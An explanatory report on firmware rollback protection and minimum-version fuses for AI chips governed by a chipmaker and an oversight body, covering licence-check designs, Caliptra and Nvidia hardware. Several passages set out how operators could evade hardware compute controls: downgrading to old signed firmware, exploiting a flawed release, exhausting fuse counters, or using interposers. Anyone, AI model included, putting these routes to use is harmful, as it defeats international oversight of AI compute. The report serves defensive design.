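# Firmware rollback protection and minimum versions on AI chips whose code is signed by two parties

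## What is a firmware downgrade, and what could it undo on a governed AI chip?

A firmware downgrade, or rollback, replaces a device's firmware with an older release. Firmware is the low-level code that starts a chip and controls its functions. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as software in nonvolatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. AI chips, the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models, get new firmware over the years as their designers fix faults and add functions.

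Most downgrades are routine. A technician installs an update, some servers crash, and the technician restores the previous release. A downgrade is more serious when the firmware enforces rules. Researchers have proposed AI chips that stop working without a regulator's permit, or that train only approved models, and the fastest way to bring such rules to chips already in data centers is a firmware update. The update would add policy code, the part of the firmware that enforces the rules, and restoring the previous release would remove it.

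Chips guard against this with a version floor, the lowest security version number they will accept. Each release carries such a number, which the signer raises when chips should reject older releases. The hardware stores the floor so that it can rise but never fall. This is harder to manage when control is shared between the company that designed the chip and an international body that oversees its use than when one company is in charge, because either may one day want to bring back an old release for reasons the other would not accept.

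### Why a valid signature is not enough

A chip first runs its boot ROM, code that the factory fixes in silicon and nobody can change afterwards. The boot ROM checks the digital signature on the next piece of code before letting it run. The chipmaker (the company that designs the chip and signs its firmware) holds a secret number, the private key, and hands out a matching public key. To sign a release, it computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does, and applies the private key to that hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the file. Forging a valid signature without the private key is practically impossible.

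Secure boot means running this check at every start. The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification by engineers from Microsoft, Google, Intel and other firms, describes the sequence. Before the chip goes into service, the manufacturer burns a hash of the public key into eFuses, on-chip bits that can be changed only once. When the chip starts, the boot ROM copies the public key and the first piece of firmware from storage into the chip's internal memory, which prevents an attacker from swapping the file between the check and its use. The boot ROM then hashes the public key and compares the result with the hash in the eFuses. If they match, it uses the key to verify the firmware's signature. The firmware runs only after it passes this check, and it then checks whatever loads next. If the hashes don't match, the chip looks for another copy or starts a recovery procedure.

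A valid signature shows that the chipmaker approved the file at some point and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the chipmaker would approve it today. Suppose a company signs a release in March, learns in June that it has a security hole, and signs a corrected one in July. The March file will still pass the signature check in August because neither the file nor the key has changed. The company can take the file off its website, but it can't delete customers' copies. It could revoke the key, but that would also invalidate every good release signed with it. The Open Compute Project therefore requires devices to have a separate mechanism that keeps older, validly signed firmware from running.

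### A licence check that one old file could remove

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a licensing scheme that would make stolen or smuggled chips stop working. A chipmaker could add it to existing chips by firmware update, within about a year by his estimate. A regulator would sign small licence files, each allowing one chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, about a week of use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. He chose cycles over finer measures because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks hours of use.

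After secure boot, the chip checks its memory for a licence and tests four things: that the licence is for this chip, that its serial number is higher than that of any licence already used, that the allowance is a sensible number (not negative, for instance), and that the regulator's signature is genuine. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number so that nobody can reuse the licence, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally. The meter counts down, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and searches for another licence. Without one, it does no computing. The regulator needs no remote access for this. An operator (whoever runs the chips, usually a data center company) could request licences by email, and if inspectors found chips missing, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them.

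Every step of this happens in firmware, so, as Petrie points out, anyone who can load different firmware can get round the entire mechanism. Secure boot blocks firmware that an attacker has written or altered, because it would lack the chipmaker's signature, but it still accepts a release that the chipmaker signed before the licence check existed. An operator could load that release without breaking any cryptography or finding a bug, and the chip would then work without a licence indefinitely because the old firmware contains no meter or halt.

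Petrie proposes a ratchet, a stored minimum version that never decreases. New chips would leave the factory with the minimum set above the last firmware release that lacked a licence check. Owners of older chips would have to raise the minimum when they install the new firmware, and Petrie wants evidence that they did, ideally a signed report from the chip. Nvidia's product brief for its H100 data center chip lists rollback protection alongside secure boot, and Petrie infers that the necessary hardware is already there.

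Petrie also points out that the ratchet blocks only releases below the minimum. If a release it still allows has a flaw in its licence check, an operator can install that release and exploit the flaw until the minimum is raised past it. He proposes testing every release thoroughly and, if a flaw still turns up, fixing it and raising the ratchet again. That works if whoever controls the ratchet is willing to raise it.

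A ratchet also doesn't help much against someone who attacks the hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a follow-up to Petrie's design, accepts that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat firmware-based licensing at a single weak point. It proposes thousands of small security blocks on each chip that would check for authorisation separately. Those blocks would have to be built into new chips, so a regulator has to rely on firmware for chips already in service.

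Other proposals also depend on rollback protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a firmware update that would forbid training across more than 16 chips, and pairs the update with rollback protection. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sketches a security module that would stop any chip whose firmware is out of date, so that users would have to update when a new release fixed a flaw.

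### A second signature

In Petrie's scheme the regulator signs licences, but the chipmaker alone signs the firmware, which includes a copy of the regulator's public key. Petrie warns that a thief with the chipmaker's private key, or an employee willing to plant a back door, could produce firmware that looks legitimate but has no working licence check. Requiring a dual signature would prevent this, because the chip would accept a release only if both the chipmaker and an oversight body, here a multilateral organisation, had signed it.

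The Open Compute Project's specification already covers devices that need one signature from the manufacturer and one from the customer, and it requires that neither can override the other. In policy writing, the second signer is usually a group of governments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, whose firmware could enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a general rule in which *n* parties hold keys and an update needs valid signatures from at least *k* of them, so the dual signature is the case where both numbers are two.

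The companion report includes pseudocode for the check, which hashes the firmware, counts the valid signatures from different authorised signers, and approves the update once the count reaches *k*. The check does not test the age of the release. An old release that was properly signed would therefore still pass, even if two signatures were required, so the report lists rollback protection among the features that the second processor should have.

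As of early December 2026, no AI chip is publicly known to require an oversight body's signature on its firmware. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms in April and found no prototype of a similar scheme, in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start. According to the survey, hardware-enforced licensing also still needed research and development.

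US law may soon require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department impose this requirement. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee cleared the act to join the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip, which do not include a second signature on the firmware. Firmware could still play a part, because *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition from the House committee's version that covers mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware as well as physical ones.

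On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its own Fleet Intelligence tool to combat GPU smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool gives no outside body a say over which firmware a chip will run.

### Who would want the old release back

Chipmakers want to sell chips and keep their customers' servers running. Petrie expects them to favour a licensing mechanism that costs little and disrupts customers as little as possible, so he wants outsiders to audit and attack the design. Chipmakers also have a reason to cooperate, because they might be able to sell chips with a working licence check to buyers whom export rules otherwise exclude. Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in a single quarter from sales of less advanced chips in China, and one senator accused the company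 of spending $5 million to lobby against an earlier export bill.

The oversight body wants the rules to keep applying to every chip. Its member states specifically want assurance that the rules also bind their rivals and that nobody can tighten or scrap them alone. If a firmware release is doubtful, the body would probably rather have a chip out of service than running in breach of the rules, while a chipmaker would lean toward keeping it running even if it might not comply.

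The operator has the most obvious motive for a downgrade. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Holders of such chips could not expect licences, so they would benefit greatly from firmware that doesn't check for one. They also have physical access to the hardware and as much time as they like. But a licensed operator whose servers crash after an update will also want the old release, and the two requests can look similar to the signers.

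A chipmaker might agree to a downgrade to rescue that customer, or to please buyers who dislike the restrictions. Requiring two signatures adds another motive, because once a chipmaker can no longer issue new firmware alone, the releases from before the agreement are the only ones it could offer without anyone else's approval, provided chips will still run them.

States could also pressure either signer. A government might order a chipmaker under its jurisdiction to help roll back domestic chips, or use its seat on the oversight body to delay a fix. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a bad version of the second case, in which a state secretly finds a flaw that compromises a very large number of chips at once, withholds its signature from the fix, and becomes the only state free of the rules.

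The same report models how tempted two blocs would be to break an agreement and race. It assumes that winning the race is worth only about one and a half times as much to each bloc as the present balance of power, and that breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75% chance of winning. Under these assumptions, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe from racing could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement. The report acknowledges that the model is simple. It also warns that when chips enforce the rules, a side that has secretly prepared a way out may gain a longer lead, because the other side needs time to remove the restrictions from its own chips. A firmware downgrade that works on every chip of a given model would be a very effective way out.

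### Eight releases

The running example here is a hypothetical chipmaker that has published eight firmware releases for one AI chip. The first four came out before any agreement on the chip's use. The oversight body began signing firmware at release 5, which introduced a licence check like Petrie's.

| Release | Signatures | Policy code | Known problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Chipmaker only | None | No rules on the chip's use |
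| 5 and 6 | Chipmaker and oversight body | Licence check with a flaw | Operators can get round the check |
| 7 | Chipmaker and oversight body | Licence check without the flaw | None |
| 8 | Chipmaker and oversight body | Licence check without the flaw | Fails on some servers |

An operator running release 7 could do harm by downgrading to release 4 or release 6. Loading release 4 would remove the licence check, and anyone who could see which firmware the chip runs would notice. Loading release 6 would be less conspicuous because the chip would still have a licence check and its firmware would still have both signatures, but an operator who knows release 6's flaw could compute without a licence.

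Going from release 8 to release 7 is also a downgrade, but the operators of the failing servers need it, and neither signer has a reason to object. A floor at release 7 would block the two harmful downgrades and allow this one. If someone had raised the floor to release 8 on the day it came out, those servers would have no working firmware left.

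## How does a chip enforce a minimum firmware version?

A chip enforces a minimum firmware version by comparing two whole numbers, the release's security version number and the chip's floor. It refuses any release whose number is below the floor. This works only if nobody can tamper with either number. Suppose releases 1 to 4 have security version number 1, releases 5 and 6 have 2, and releases 7 and 8 have 3. A chip with a floor of 3 will run releases 7 and 8 and refuse the first six. Release 8 can share release 7's number because going back to release 7 is harmless.

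Caliptra is a convenient hardware example because its whole design is public. It is a small security block that chip designers build into larger data center chips to check firmware and report what is running. It began at the Open Compute Project, and CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group within the Linux Foundation, now maintains it.

### The check at startup

Caliptra's boot ROM runs the check whenever the chip powers up. The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, has twelve steps, which condense to six:

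1. Read the floor. A companion microcontroller copies it from the fuses into registers, small memory cells inside Caliptra, which then lock.
2. Check that the release's public keys match the hashes in the fuses and that nobody has cancelled them.
3. Verify the signatures on the release's header, from both the chip's vendor and its owner.
4. Check the contents. The signed header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains a hash of each piece of firmware.
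5. Read the security version number from the signed part of the release and compare it with the floor.
6. Start the firmware if its number is at least as high as the floor. Otherwise refuse it, even though the signatures are valid.

If *s* is the number in the release and *f* is the floor in the fuses, the rule is:

boot = (signatures and hashes are valid) AND (*s* ≥ *f*)

If the chip's minimum is 3, it accepts release 7, which carries the number 3, and rejects release 6, which carries a 2. This number must be in the signed part of the release, because otherwise an operator could change release 6's 2 to a 3. The boot ROM volume of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes a separate field for the ordinary release number, which isn't used in this check, so a company can label its releases however it likes.

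The effect of a refusal depends on when it happens. At power-up, the ROM reports a fatal error, and the chip cannot do anything until it receives other firmware. Caliptra can also switch firmware without a restart, and if the new release fails the check, the chip keeps running its current firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* adds an earlier check for updates that arrive over the management network. The running firmware compares the security version numbers before it installs anything, so a mistaken downgrade fails while the working release is still in place. The boot ROM repeats the comparison later, because an attacker might bypass the running firmware by writing an old release directly into storage.

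### Storing a number that can only rise

Most designs store the minimum version in eFuses because it needs memory that nobody can rewrite. To burn an eFuse, the chip sends a pulse of high current through a tiny conductor. According to All About Circuits, the current physically moves the conductor's material, which permanently changes the fuse from low resistance to high. The chip reads an intact fuse as 0 and a burned one as 1. A mistake can't be undone, and NXP's *Fuse Usage on i.MX Devices* (2026) warns that a wrong burn can permanently disable a device.

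Ordinary binary numbers don't work on these bits. The table shows how eight fuses would store a minimum version in ordinary binary and in thermometer code, which fills up from one end like the liquid in a thermometer.

| Floor | Ordinary binary | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000000 | 00000000 |
| 1 | 00000001 | 00000001 |
| 2 | 00000010 | 00000011 |
| 3 | 00000011 | 00000111 |
| 4 | 00000100 | 00001111 |
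| 8 | 00001000 | 11111111 |

Suppose a ninth release carries the number 4 and requires the floor to rise from 3 to 4. In ordinary binary, one bit has to change from 0 to 1 and two have to change from 1 to 0, but a burned fuse can't return to 0. If the chip burned only the new bit, the fuses would read 00000111, which is 7, and the chip would reject the ninth release because its number is below 7.

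In thermometer code, a floor of *n* is a row of *n* ones, or 2^*n* − 1 if you read the row as a binary number. To raise the floor from 3 to 4, the chip burns only the fourth fuse. Lowering the floor would mean restoring a burned fuse. CHIPS Alliance calls this one-hot encoding, although many engineers use that term only for codes with a single 1.

Eight fuses can hold only the values 0 to 8 in thermometer code, compared with 0 to 255 in binary. Microchip's *13.6 Counters* lists an anti-rollback counter of this kind on the PIC32CX-BZ3 microcontroller. The counter uses 255 fuses to hold a number that would fit into eight ordinary bits. Thermometer code wastes less than this comparison suggests, because every increase has to burn at least one fuse, so no code could record more than eight increases on eight fuses.

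### Dead fuses, power cuts and running out

A burned fuse may read as 0 if it fails, which would lower any minimum version that depended on it. Computer memory usually handles such errors with an error-correcting code, which stores a few check bits calculated from the data. That doesn't work for a minimum version stored in fuses, because each time the version rises, some check bits would have to change from 1 back to 0, which fuses can't do. According to CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses*, the check would most likely fail after the second burn.

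Caliptra's designers recommend three fuses for every bit instead. A floor of 3 in an eight-step counter then looks like this:

111 111 111 000 000 000 000 000

The chip counts a group as 1 if any of its three fuses reads 1. If a fuse in the third group fails, the group reads 110 and still counts as 1. It would still count after a second failure, whereas a majority vote would then read the group as 0. CHIPS Alliance prefers the any-of-three rule because fuses are far more likely to get stuck at 0 than to flip to 1 on their own. If one did flip, the minimum version would rise by a step and the chip might reject good firmware. That would inconvenience the operator but wouldn't allow an old release to run again, so it is probably the better way to fail for a chip that enforces rules.

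Power can also fail during a burn. If it fails after two steps of raising the floor from 3 to 6, the fuses read 5. At the next start, the release still requests 6, so the ROM burns the last step. The floor never drops below 3 during this process. If power fails when only one of a bit's three copies has been burned, the bit still counts as 1. The ROM burns fuses only when the requested floor is above the stored one. Read literally, that rule would leave the other two copies unburned, even though CHIPS Alliance expects the next start to complete an interrupted burn. The floor would still hold, but with less protection against a dead fuse.

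A chip can raise its minimum version only until the fuses run out. The main Caliptra specification requires room for at least 64 steps, which chipmakers are expected to use sparingly. Its fuse map sets aside 128 bits for the main firmware's floor, which would last 32 years if the floor rose every three months. With three fuses per bit, those 128 bits take 384 fuses. The optional floors for individual components have far fewer bits. CHIPS Alliance's sample configuration gives them eight each, enough for only two years at the same pace.

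When a Caliptra floor reaches its maximum, the chip still enforces it and can accept new releases, but nobody can raise the floor again. If the newest release has a security hole, operators will be able to load it for the rest of the chip's life unless the signers find another way to block it. Silicon Labs makes processors for connected devices, and its *SE Anti-Rollback OTP Bit Consumption* explains that some of its chips enter an "end of life" state once the counter is full. They then accept no more firmware updates, so an update can neither downgrade the firmware nor fix it. Neither outcome is good for an oversight body, so a chip meant to enforce an agreement for a decade or more should have plenty of spare fuses.

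### Who burns the fuses, and when

In Caliptra, only the companion microcontroller's boot ROM raises the minimum version, and it does so before the replaceable firmware takes control. When the security block has authenticated a release whose number is above the minimum, it signals the microcontroller, whose ROM burns the fuses needed to raise the minimum to that number. For the optional component list, which has its own minimum, the ROM also reads the new value back from the fuses to check that the burn worked.

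CHIPS Alliance doesn't let ordinary firmware burn the counter's fuses, because ordinary firmware is more exposed to attack. An attacker who found a bug in it might otherwise be able to burn every fuse, and the chip would then refuse all existing firmware. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hardware and software weaknesses, lists this as one of two dangers of a version number that attackers can change. The other is that they lower the number and load an old release. Fuses prevent attackers from lowering the number, but stopping them from raising it requires strict control over who can burn the fuses.

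The ROM raises the floor only when the chip starts a signed release with a higher floor number. Neither an operator nor the chipmaker can raise it by sending the chip a command; someone has to deliver such a release. A chip that never starts release 7 will therefore never get a floor of 3.

CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* may leave a gap in this arrangement, because it defines a general command for writing fuses while the chip is running. The command rejects any write that would turn a 1 back into a 0, so it can't lower a floor, but it could raise one. Only authorised callers can use it, and each chip's designer decides how to authorise them. The optional component floors are in a vendor area of the fuses that the command can write to, so the designer would have to block the command there for the ROM-only rule to hold.

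Other companies let later software burn the fuses. On Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules, small computers for robots and similar devices, the early boot code makes the same comparison between the release and the fuses. But according to Nvidia's *Rollback Protection*, a later stage of the boot software burns the new floor, and only if the customer has first burned a fuse that turns the feature on. oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version*, part of a programming interface for graphics chips and other accelerators, lets the user decide when to raise the floor. It includes one function that reads the security version from the fuses and another that sets it, so a user can install a release, try it out, and raise the floor afterwards. That is useful for a company that looks after its own machines, but an operator who wants to be able to downgrade can choose never to call the second function.

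### The number a release carries and the floor it requests

A release can carry one number and request a lower floor. In CHIPS Alliance's example, a release carries 10 and requests a floor of 7. A chip running it can still go back to releases that carry 7, 8 or 9. If *r* is the floor that the release requests, the chip's new floor is:

new *f* = max(*f*, *r*), where *r* ≤ *s*

Taking the maximum lets a release leave the floor unchanged but never lower it. The condition that *r* can't exceed *s* prevents a release from setting a floor that the release itself would fail. If the signers request too high a floor by mistake, they can't undo it, and the chip can then move only to firmware whose number is at least as high as the new floor.

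Most of the firmware allows less choice of floor than the example suggests. For Caliptra's own firmware and for the main manifest (the signed list that covers the rest of the chip's firmware), the requested floor is always the release's own number. The chip raises its floor to that number the first time it starts the release. Only an optional component manifest can specify a lower floor. It lists up to 127 pieces of firmware for other parts of the chip, each with its number and requested floor.

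This matters for the servers on which release 8 fails. Suppose release 8 carried a 4 instead of a 3. If the 4 were in the main manifest, each server would raise its floor to 4 before the new firmware started, and by the time the operator discovered the failure, they could no longer go back to release 7. If the 4 were in the component manifest with a requested floor of 3, and the main manifest still carried a 3, the operator could go back.

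The component floors are also weaker because the ROM skips them all if the signed firmware doesn't contain a component manifest. An older signed release without one would therefore get past them, unless its main number was below the main floor. The ROM also skips any component that the chip's designer hasn't assigned to a set of fuses, and only logs a warning. An oversight body that wanted to protect policy code in a separate component would have to make sure that the component has its own fuses and that the main floor excludes every release that predates the component manifest.

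Caliptra also has a key ladder, described in the CHIPS Alliance ROM specification, that limits what older firmware can do even when the floor allows it to run. At startup the ROM takes a secret unique to the chip and repeatedly applies a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The number of rounds is the highest possible security version number minus the number of the firmware being started. If the highest number is 128, firmware numbered 4 receives the result after 124 rounds and firmware numbered 3 receives the result after 125. The newer firmware can compute one more round and read data that the older firmware encrypted. The older firmware can't reverse a round, so an operator who downgrades loses access to data that the newer firmware encrypted.

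That deters the operator if the chip holds something they need. It would do little to protect a licence check, because releases 1 to 4 can run any computation without a licence or a secret key.

### Keeping the floor somewhere else

Fuses take up space, and a chip may have dozens of pieces of firmware. Nvidia found that the Jetson processor didn't have enough fuses to give each piece its own floor, and customers can change the set of pieces. So Nvidia puts most of the floors in a signed configuration file and uses fuses to protect only that file, with a 128-step floor for its version number. At startup the chip checks that the file isn't out of date, then uses the floors in it to check everything else.

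In Nvidia's sample file, one component has gone up one version and another has gone up two, so the file is at version 3. All the components share the same 128 steps. To raise a component's minimum version, someone has to sign and install a new file, because the chip can't change the existing one without invalidating its signature. Nvidia demonstrates the result by setting a boot component's minimum version to 3 and then installing version 1. The chip reports 3 as the expected version and stops.

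Silicon Labs uses rewritable memory inside the chip's security block, together with a fuse counter. An attacker might save a copy of the memory's contents and put it back later, so each time the chip updates the memory, it also burns a fuse in the counter, which prevents anyone from restoring an earlier copy. One fuse can therefore protect a change of any size. Erasing a region of code also uses one fuse, locking the debugging port uses one, and updating the security block's own firmware uses three. The counter starts with at least about 16,000 fuses, enough for more than 5,000 such firmware updates, which is plenty for normal use. On an AI chip, however, an operator who wanted to keep the current firmware's flaws might erase and rewrite the memory repeatedly until the counter was full and the chip could no longer accept a fix.

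A chip can also store the full minimum version number in a new record each time it changes. Microchip's *2.9.1.4.3 Anti-Rollback* describes this method, in which the records go into one-time-programmable memory and the user has to lock each record. A record can hold any version number, but each new one uses more memory.

The floor can be on a separate chip. Microchip's *CEC173x TFLX Data Sheet DS00005397* (2024) describes a security controller that checks the firmware of up to two other processors and offers rollback protection for them. A server maker could use one to protect a processor that has no floor of its own. But CHIPS Alliance warns that someone with physical access and reasonable skill can get past a separate security chip with an interposer, a device that sits on the connection to the storage chip. The interposer could supply the approved firmware when the security chip checks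 it and an old release when the processor loads it. A floor inside the processor is much harder to reach. Operators of AI chips have the hardware in their own buildings, so a separate chip seems a poor place for a floor meant to restrict them.

### Cancelling the signing key

A chip can also reject old firmware by cancelling the key that signed it. Intel uses this method on its Stratix 10 chips, whose circuits customers can reconfigure. Intel's *AN 933* (2020) explains that each signing key has an identification number and a matching eFuse. Burning that fuse makes the chip reject everything that depends on the key. Intel's keys and the chip owner's keys have separate sets of fuses.

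To get the effect of a floor, the signers have to change keys whenever they would otherwise raise the security version number. Suppose key A signed releases 1 to 4, key B signed 5 and 6, and key C signed 7 and 8. Cancelling A and B leaves only releases 7 and 8, as a floor of 3 would. But the keys have no order, so cancelling B doesn't also cancel A. If someone cancels B and forgets A, the chip will refuse releases 5 and 6, which have a flawed licence check, but still run releases 1 to 4, which have none. A floor can't leave this gap because it excludes every release with a lower security version number.

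Keys also run out sooner, because a Caliptra chip has room for only four vendor keys of the main type, plus four or 32 of a second type meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. A company that cancels a key it has used for years also has to sign its good releases again with a new one.

If somebody steals a signing key, only cancelling that key helps. Raising the minimum version would not stop the thief, who can sign new firmware with any security version number. Once the chip has burned the fuse for the stolen key, it rejects all firmware signed with that key, whatever the version number. Caliptra therefore checks for both cancelled keys and old version numbers each time it powers up.

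## Who controls version floors on chips sold today?

On the AI chips in today's data centers, the chipmaker seems to control the version floor. Nvidia signs all the firmware for its H100 and Blackwell chips but has published little about how they reject old releases. The owner decides when to install a release and probably accepts whatever floor comes with it. Nvidia's car computers, Intel's reconfigurable chips and Caliptra give the buyer a formal role, and their documentation is much more detailed.

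### Nvidia's data center chips

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how Nvidia built up firmware protections over four generations of GPUs, the processors it sells for AI. The V100 could detect whether anyone had tampered with its startup firmware. The T4 kept the firmware encrypted, which made it harder for attackers to search for security holes. Servers with the next generation, Ampere, gained a separate microcontroller that checks whether Nvidia has revoked the firmware. The H100, from the Hopper generation that followed, has circuits on the GPU itself that verify the firmware's signature.

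Nvidia also lists firmware revocation among the features it introduced before Hopper. Like a version floor, revocation makes a chip reject releases it would once have accepted. But the term could mean that the chip compares version numbers, cancels keys or checks a list of banned releases, and the last two can leave gaps that a floor would not.

The H100 product brief that Petrie relied on lists rollback protection. The specifications in the November 2022 edition (Nvidia, 2022) list secure boot but not rollback protection or key revocation. Nvidia may have added these features later, or may only have described them later.

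The same edition puts "CEC" beside secure boot and requires CEC firmware version 2.0025 or later. Microchip's CEC173x security controllers share that prefix, so the H100 card probably carries a Microchip controller that checks the GPU's firmware. The card keeps its startup firmware in a memory chip of about one megabyte. If the version floor is in the controller rather than the GPU, an interposer on the connection to that memory chip might bypass it.

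More recent documents mention rollback in connection with confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data and code from the company that runs the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list software rollback among the attacks this mode should withstand on both Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, but exclude sophisticated physical attacks. They explain how a counter prevents an attacker from resending a recorded encrypted message, but not what prevents the server's operator from loading old firmware.

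The GPU might refuse to run the old release, or it might run it and include the version in its attestation, the signed report of its firmware, so that the customer can decline to send data. The second method would protect customers, but it wouldn't stop an operator from downgrading chips for its own use, because that operator has no customer to satisfy.

### What "not supported" could mean

Nvidia's most direct statement about firmware rollback concerns HGX Hopper, its boards that hold several Hopper GPUs. The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of the confidential computing features that once they have firmware 1.8.0 or later, rollback to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported".

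This could mean that 1.8.0 raises a floor in the hardware, so the board then refuses older firmware. It could also mean that 1.8.0 stores its settings in a form that 1.7.1 can't read, or that Nvidia hasn't tested the change and won't help customers who try it. The notice gives no reason, mentions no fuses, and leaves open whether the limit applies to owners who don't use confidential computing.

Whatever the reason, Nvidia made the decision, and each owner put it into effect by installing 1.8.0. Owners who install it can't count on going back to 1.7.1 if 1.8.0 turns out to have a fault that affects them, and they might have to wait for Nvidia to publish a fix. An earlier version had such a fault. According to the same page, users of one mode should install 1.7.0 because 1.6.0 might make a GPU lose its connection to the server during startup.

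Nvidia's *Known Issues* describes a rollback failure on the DGX B200, a Blackwell server whose firmware comes in bundles. After installing bundle 26.07.1, an owner can't return the retimers, small chips that clean up fast signals travelling between other chips, to an earlier bundle. The cause probably isn't a version floor, because the retimer firmware has the same version in both bundles and Nvidia attributes the failure to a design limitation. The notice doesn't list the same restriction for the GPUs.

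B200 GPU firmware can also fail a verification check when an owner updates to a newer version. An update from a version before 97.00.5E to one after 97.00.7C may fail because the two use incompatible data structures, so the owner has to install an intermediate version first. A chip's failure to load a release therefore doesn't prove that it has a version floor. To confirm a floor, an oversight body would need the chip's specification, or tests on sample chips with releases that differ only in their security version number.

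B200 owners have to download firmware by hand from Nvidia's support portal, and they can't update the GPUs separately from the rest of the GPU tray. An owner who doesn't download new firmware keeps the old version and its floor, if there is one. Because one package covers the whole tray, an owner who downgrades because of a fault in one component may have to reinstall old GPU firmware too.

Nvidia's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*, which cover a network card used in AI servers, similarly list downgrades to anything before release 40.45.1020 as unsupported. This is more evidence that Nvidia sometimes prevents downgrades, but it concerns a different chip and again describes what Nvidia supports, which may differ from what the hardware allows.

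### Nvidia's car computers: two sets of fuses, one floor

Nvidia has published far more about DRIVE, its computers for cars. An equipment maker, such as a car company or one of its suppliers, buys the computer and adds its own software. Nvidia's *Ratcheting* describes how Nvidia and the equipment maker share control of the version floor for Nvidia's firmware.

The chip has two sets of fuses for this floor. Nvidia burns one set at its production line, and no software can change it afterwards. The other set belongs to the equipment maker, and the computer can burn it after the sale. If *n* is the number in Nvidia's fuses and *m* is the number in the equipment maker's, the floor is:

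*f* = *n* + *m*

For the early boot firmware, Nvidia has seven fuses that hold a binary number from 0 to 127. The equipment maker has 32 fuses in thermometer code, which allow 32 increases. The table shows two computers of the same model that Nvidia built at different times.

| Computer | Nvidia's fuses | Equipment maker's fuses | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, when new | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A, after two increases in the field | 3 | 2 | 5 |
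| B, built a year later | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Computer A runs firmware with the number 4 when the computer is new, but rejects it after the two increases. Computer B rejects it from the day it leaves the factory, although its equipment maker has never burned a fuse. Nvidia can therefore block old firmware without anyone's help on computers that haven't been built yet, but it depends on the equipment maker to do so on computers already sold.

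Suppose Nvidia now fixes a serious security hole and signs firmware with the number 6. The equipment maker installs it on computer A, where the floor is 5. At the next start, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The boot ROM compares 6 with the floor and lets the firmware run.
2. The firmware passes its number to the bootloader, a program that runs later in the startup sequence.
3. The bootloader reads the opt-in fuse. If the equipment maker hasn't burned it, the floor stays at 5.
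4. The computer keeps two copies of its firmware, so that it can start from the second if the first fails. The bootloader takes the lower of their two numbers.
5. The bootloader checks the supply voltages and the chip's temperature. If they aren't suitable for burning fuses, it carries on and tries again at the next start.
6. If both copies have the number 6, the bootloader burns one more of the equipment maker's fuses. The floor is now 3 + 3 = 6.

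The bootloader uses the lower number so that the backup copy remains usable. If the main copy has number 6 and the backup still has 5, raising the floor to 6 would leave the computer without a working backup. But this rule lets an equipment maker keep the floor from rising by never updating the backup. On an AI chip, an operator could do the same.

The opt-in fuse gives the equipment maker an irreversible choice, but Nvidia notes that only software enforces it. The hardware would presumably accept a request to burn the floor fuses even if the equipment maker had not opted in, so the opt-in fuse can't be relied on to stop an attacker from raising the floor.

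Malicious software that burned all 32 of the equipment maker's fuses on computer A would raise the floor to 35 and disable the computer. To prevent this, the bootloader turns off fuse burning before it hands control to the operating system. It does so only on computers with a burned "SecurityMode" fuse. This lock must end when the computer restarts, because the bootloader may then need to burn more fuses.

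The bootloader still reports to the operating system whether the floor rose, the burn failed, or the equipment maker had not opted in. An equipment maker raising the floor across a fleet can use this to find the cars where it didn't work.

For most of Nvidia's DRIVE firmware, the program that loads the firmware compares its version number with the minimum, and the firmware then repeats the check itself. Firmware for some helper processors, which Nvidia calls Falcon, has only the second check; Nvidia lists the first as still to be determined. A check inside the firmware can't stop a release that Nvidia wrote before adding the check, because that release would start without comparing anything. Policy code on an AI chip would need the loader's check, since the releases that check has to exclude may be much older than the agreement.

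The equipment maker alone controls the floor for its own software, with no Nvidia fuses to add. As on the Jetson modules, the fuses protect a configuration file that holds the other minimum versions.

The arrangement is still current. Nvidia's *Version Control and Anti-Rollback*, from a developer guide last updated in August 2026, lists the opt-in fuse and the separate levels for Nvidia's software. Nvidia's newer documentation still describes the company burning its own fuses at the production line.

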